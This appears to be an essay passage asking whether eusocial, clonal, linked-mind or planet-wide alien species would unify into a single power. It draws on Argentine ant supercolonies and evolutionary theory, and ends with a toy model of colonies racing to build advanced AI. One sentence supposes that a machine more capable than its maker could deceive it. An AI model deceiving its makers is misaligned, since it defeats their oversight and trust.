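A recognition cue, the blend of waxy chemicals on each ant's body, holds a supercolony together from day to day. A worker accepts any ant with the right blend, even one it has never met. Moffett calls such groups anonymous societies. Chimpanzees and elephants must know every member of their group individually, which usually limits the group to about a hundred. A shared cue does not limit group size in this way, though Moffett notes that only humans and a few ant species form societies that can grow indefinitely.

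The same cue makes it very hard for two colonies to merge, because an adult ant cannot normally change colonies. Two Argentine ant colonies can only fight or keep apart, and fighting may deepen the division. *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles* reports that workers are more aggressive toward outsiders after fighting them. Human societies also use shared cues, such as languages and flags, but people can learn a new language or change citizenship, so two states can unite by agreement. Intelligent aliens might engineer a common cue, but they would first have to want one. They might also learn to forge a rival's cue and enter its colony unopposed, as some parasites of ants already do.

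A supercolony isn't a singleton either, because nothing in it makes decisions for the whole. No ant in Portugal can direct ants in Italy. The biologist Deborah Gordon, whom Moffett criticizes, denies that the ants even function as one giant colony, because they share food mainly among nearby nests. Moffett answers that the boundary of a society depends on whom its members accept, not on how much they exchange, and he makes a good case that the supercolony is one society. But acceptance doesn't rule out killing. *Factors triggering queen executions in the Argentine ant* describes how workers execute some of their own queens every spring. The ants show that a shared cue can prevent war among a trillion individuals without a government. An intelligent species with such a cue might find a government much easier to set up, but only among individuals who share the cue.

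Isolation could also create new borders. Moffett mentions that the ants on Corsica, which seem to be a long-separated part of the European supercolony, may be drifting away from its common cue. If the cue changed enough, the two populations would attack each other when they met again. Colonies around different stars would be far more isolated than Corsica.

### What natural selection implies about aliens

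The evidence so far comes from insects on one planet, and aliens may not resemble insects. But evolutionary biologists have argued that we can still use natural selection to predict some things about aliens. Anything complex enough for us to recognize as life must have undergone natural selection or been designed by something that did, because we know of no other process that produces bodies with many parts working toward a common purpose.

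On Earth, the largest increases in complexity came when separate individuals combined into a new kind of individual. Genes combined into genomes, two kinds of simple cell into the complex cell, cells into bodies, and insects into eusocial colonies. After each major transition, the parts could reproduce only as members of the whole and had almost no conflict with one another. For this to happen, their interests must be aligned. A body grows from a single cell, so all its cells begin with the same genes. Eusocial insects evolved from families whose queen had mated once, so her offspring were full siblings. The two partners in the complex cell were unrelated, but neither could reproduce without the other.

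If this reasoning is right, every complex alien is made of smaller units that once lived independently, and some mechanism has removed most of the conflict between units at each level. Evolution on some planets might have gone further than on Earth and produced societies of societies, in which colonies specialize and depend on one another completely.

This supports the proposal less than it first seems to. Another transition or two might unite a planet, but natural selection could not drive the last one, because selection needs a population of competitors. Cells became loyal parts of a body because bodies competed with other bodies, and workers became loyal parts of a colony because colonies competed with other colonies. Each transition removed conflict among the parts but left the wholes competing. With no population of competing planets, the last few units on a planet would have to unite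 by conquest, agreement or luck. Eusocial aliens would reach that step with fewer and larger units than humans, but they would still have to unite them in one of these ways.

### Whether a eusocial species could become technological

Eusociality is rare but very successful. In *Risk management of solitary and eusocial reproduction*, Fu, Kocher and Nowak (2014) estimate that it has evolved perhaps 20 to 25 times among animals. Only about 2% of known insect species are eusocial, but they may account for nearly half the weight of all insects. Bees have lost the trait at least nine times, about twice as often as they evolved it.

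Their model suggests why. A queen who founds a colony is vulnerable until she has workers, so eusociality can produce more offspring on average and still fail more often. Let s be the average number of offspring a solitary female leaves, and e the number a queen leaves once she has enough help. In the simplest version, where a single worker is enough, eusocial queens leave more offspring on average when

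e > 1 + s

but their line is less likely to die out only when

e > s(1 + s)

If s is 2, e must be above 3 to meet the first condition and above 6 to meet the second. These thresholds affect how common eusocial aliens are, but have little bearing on whether they could invent anything.

No eusocial insect has come close to developing technology. Leafcutter ants grow fungus in underground gardens and divide the work among workers of different sizes, but they inherit this way of farming and do not improve it within a lifetime. Honeybees dance to tell one another where food is, and bumblebees can learn tricks by watching other bees. But a honeybee's brain has about a million neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Insect workers can also have little time to learn, as Giraud and colleagues put the average life of an Argentine ant worker at less than five months.

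Eusociality doesn't require the small brains and short lives of insects, however. Naked mole-rats are eusocial mammals that can live for more than thirty years. Each colony has its own dialect of chirps, which pups learn. A larger animal with the same social system might develop language more easily than humans did, since colony members with the same interests have little reason to lie to each other. But one leading explanation of human intelligence is that our ancestors needed it to compete and form alliances within their groups, and workers with no rivals in their colony would have had less use for it.

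Nowak and colleagues say that humans can be "loosely" described as eusocial. The best case for this is that people share the care of children, divide labour to an extreme degree, and fight and die for groups of strangers. Women also typically live for decades after they stop having children, and often help to raise their grandchildren. But most people have children of their own, and nobody is born into a sterile caste, so humans do not meet the stricter definitions, which require permanent castes. Critics of Wilson's later work also object that people cooperate partly for reputation, pay and fear of punishment, and that many who die for a group were forced to fight.

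The dispute over whether humans are eusocial has limited bearing on unification, because neither answer provides an example of eusociality uniting a civilization. If humans are eusocial, the only known eusocial species with advanced technology is divided into about two hundred states. Otherwise, we know of no such species.

### Clones

Aliens might instead be genetically identical. For clones r is 1, so by Hamilton's rule selection favors helping whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. Yet according to Nowak and colleagues, among the many animals that reproduce by cloning, only one major group, the aphids that live in plant galls, has become eusocial. Even in ants, cloning does not guarantee a division between breeders and workers. SpaceWar's *Successful ant colonies hint at how societies evolve* (2018) describes a species whose queenless colonies consist of identical workers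 that all reproduce at the same time.

One reason is that the evolution of helping depends on how closely related individuals are compared with their competitors. If everyone on a planet is a copy of everyone else, helping a neighbour spreads the shared genes no more than helping a competitor does. A mutant that helps only copies of itself could then gain at the others' expense. Identical genes also don't remove every conflict of interest, since human identical twins can still compete for the same job.

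The number of independent agents depends on how many groups of clones treat one another as outsiders. There could be one group if all the clones shared a single recognition cue, or thousands if each valley had its own. With more than one group, a technological lead would matter about as much as it does among human states. Clones might be more vulnerable in one respect, because a disease or persuasive argument that worked on one might work on all. The leading group could then defeat every rival with one weapon, but might be afraid to use it because it would also work on its own members.

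### Linked minds

In another kind of collective, separate brains exchange thoughts directly and quickly. Distance would not prevent this on a single planet. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around an Earth-sized planet, less time than a person takes to react to a flash. The link's capacity might be a tighter limit, since about 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain.

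Fast communication doesn't by itself make two minds want the same thing. Traders on the same exchange learn one another's prices within milliseconds and still compete. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins whose skulls and brains are joined, reportedly share some sensations, and each can apparently see what the other is looking at. Yet they have different personalities and sometimes disagree. Linked minds would act as one agent only if they also pooled their decisions or came to share goals.

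If they did, the number of players would be the number of separate networks. A species whose natural link reached only a few hundred metres might form thousands of them. If the species later built radios that carried the same signals, the networks could merge if they trusted one another enough to connect. Connecting would be dangerous because a rival could use the link to take over a network from the inside.

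A technological lead might therefore matter more than it does among humans. The first network to extend its range would gain minds and use them to improve the link. That network might absorb the rest of the planet without a war if joining were irreversible. But if other networks could refuse connections or disrupt its signals, several might last indefinitely.

### A planet-wide organism

A single organism covering its whole planet is the extreme case. It would have no rivals there to gain a lead over. If it could make decisions as a unit, it would be a singleton before it had any technology.

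It is hard to see how such a creature would evolve. A complex organism needs ancestors that competed, so at some stage one of them would have had to displace or absorb all the others. Very large organisms do exist on Earth. One seagrass plant off Western Australia has spread by cloning across about 180 km of seabed, but it has no brain, and nothing coordinates its two ends.

The organism would also have trouble staying united. Each new animal body grows from one cell, which clears out most of the mutations that made some cells compete with others in the previous generation. A planetary organism that never reproduced could not clear out mutations this way. Over millions of years, its parts could accumulate different mutations and begin to compete, as cancer cells do in a body, unless it policed them very effectively.

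Technology could also give the organism its first rival, if the organism built a machine more capable than itself. The machine's lead would matter a great deal, and an organism that had never dealt with another mind might be easy to deceive.

### A few colonies compared with many nations

Most of these cases leave more than one major power, and these powers might be more dangerous to one another than human states are. Suppose three intelligent supercolonies share a planet. With so few rivals, the first to develop advanced AI would probably have a longer lead than it would have among two hundred states. No worker would leave for a better-paid job at a rival colony, so the leader's discoveries would spread more slowly. The colony could also put its whole workforce on the project without persuading voters or shareholders.

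A colony would also be harder to deter. Human governments avoid nuclear war largely because it would kill their citizens, but a colony might regard workers as replaceable, so its rivals would have to threaten something it could not replace. In a colony with one queen, that would be the queen, and killing her might defeat the colony as quickly as capturing Atahualpa crippled the Inca empire. Argentine ants have about one queen for every hundred workers, so a colony organized like theirs would not depend on any single queen.

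Losing the race would probably also be worse for a supercolony than for a human state. Human states that lose a war usually survive in some form, while a defeated supercolony might expect extermination. In the racing model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon, two countries could both stay cautious when racing raised their payoff by 24 but the added danger lowered it by 30. If extermination lowered the loser's payoff from 20 to −50, the gain from racing would rise to 45, and both colonies would race despite the danger.

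Whether racing harder makes a singleton more likely depends on what happens if no leader takes over. For humans, an illustrative 40% chance for each of the four steps gave a 2.6% chance of takeover by a leader. Suppose that for these colonies, a lead has a 60% chance of lasting, a 50% chance of becoming control, and a 60% chance of remaining in control, while the other step stays at 40%. The chance of takeover is then 7.2%, nearly three times as high. But colonies that cannot accept outsiders would find it harder to merge or agree on a common authority. If the chance of their doing so when no leader takes over fell from 30% to 10%, the total chance of a singleton would be about 16%, half the human figure of 32%. If it stayed at 30%, the total would be 35%.

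In this example, the two effects cancel when the chance of a later merger or agreement is about 26%. Below that, eusocial aliens would unify less often than humans. Because such a small change in this chance reverses the result, the available evidence can't show whether a eusocial origin makes unification more or less likely.
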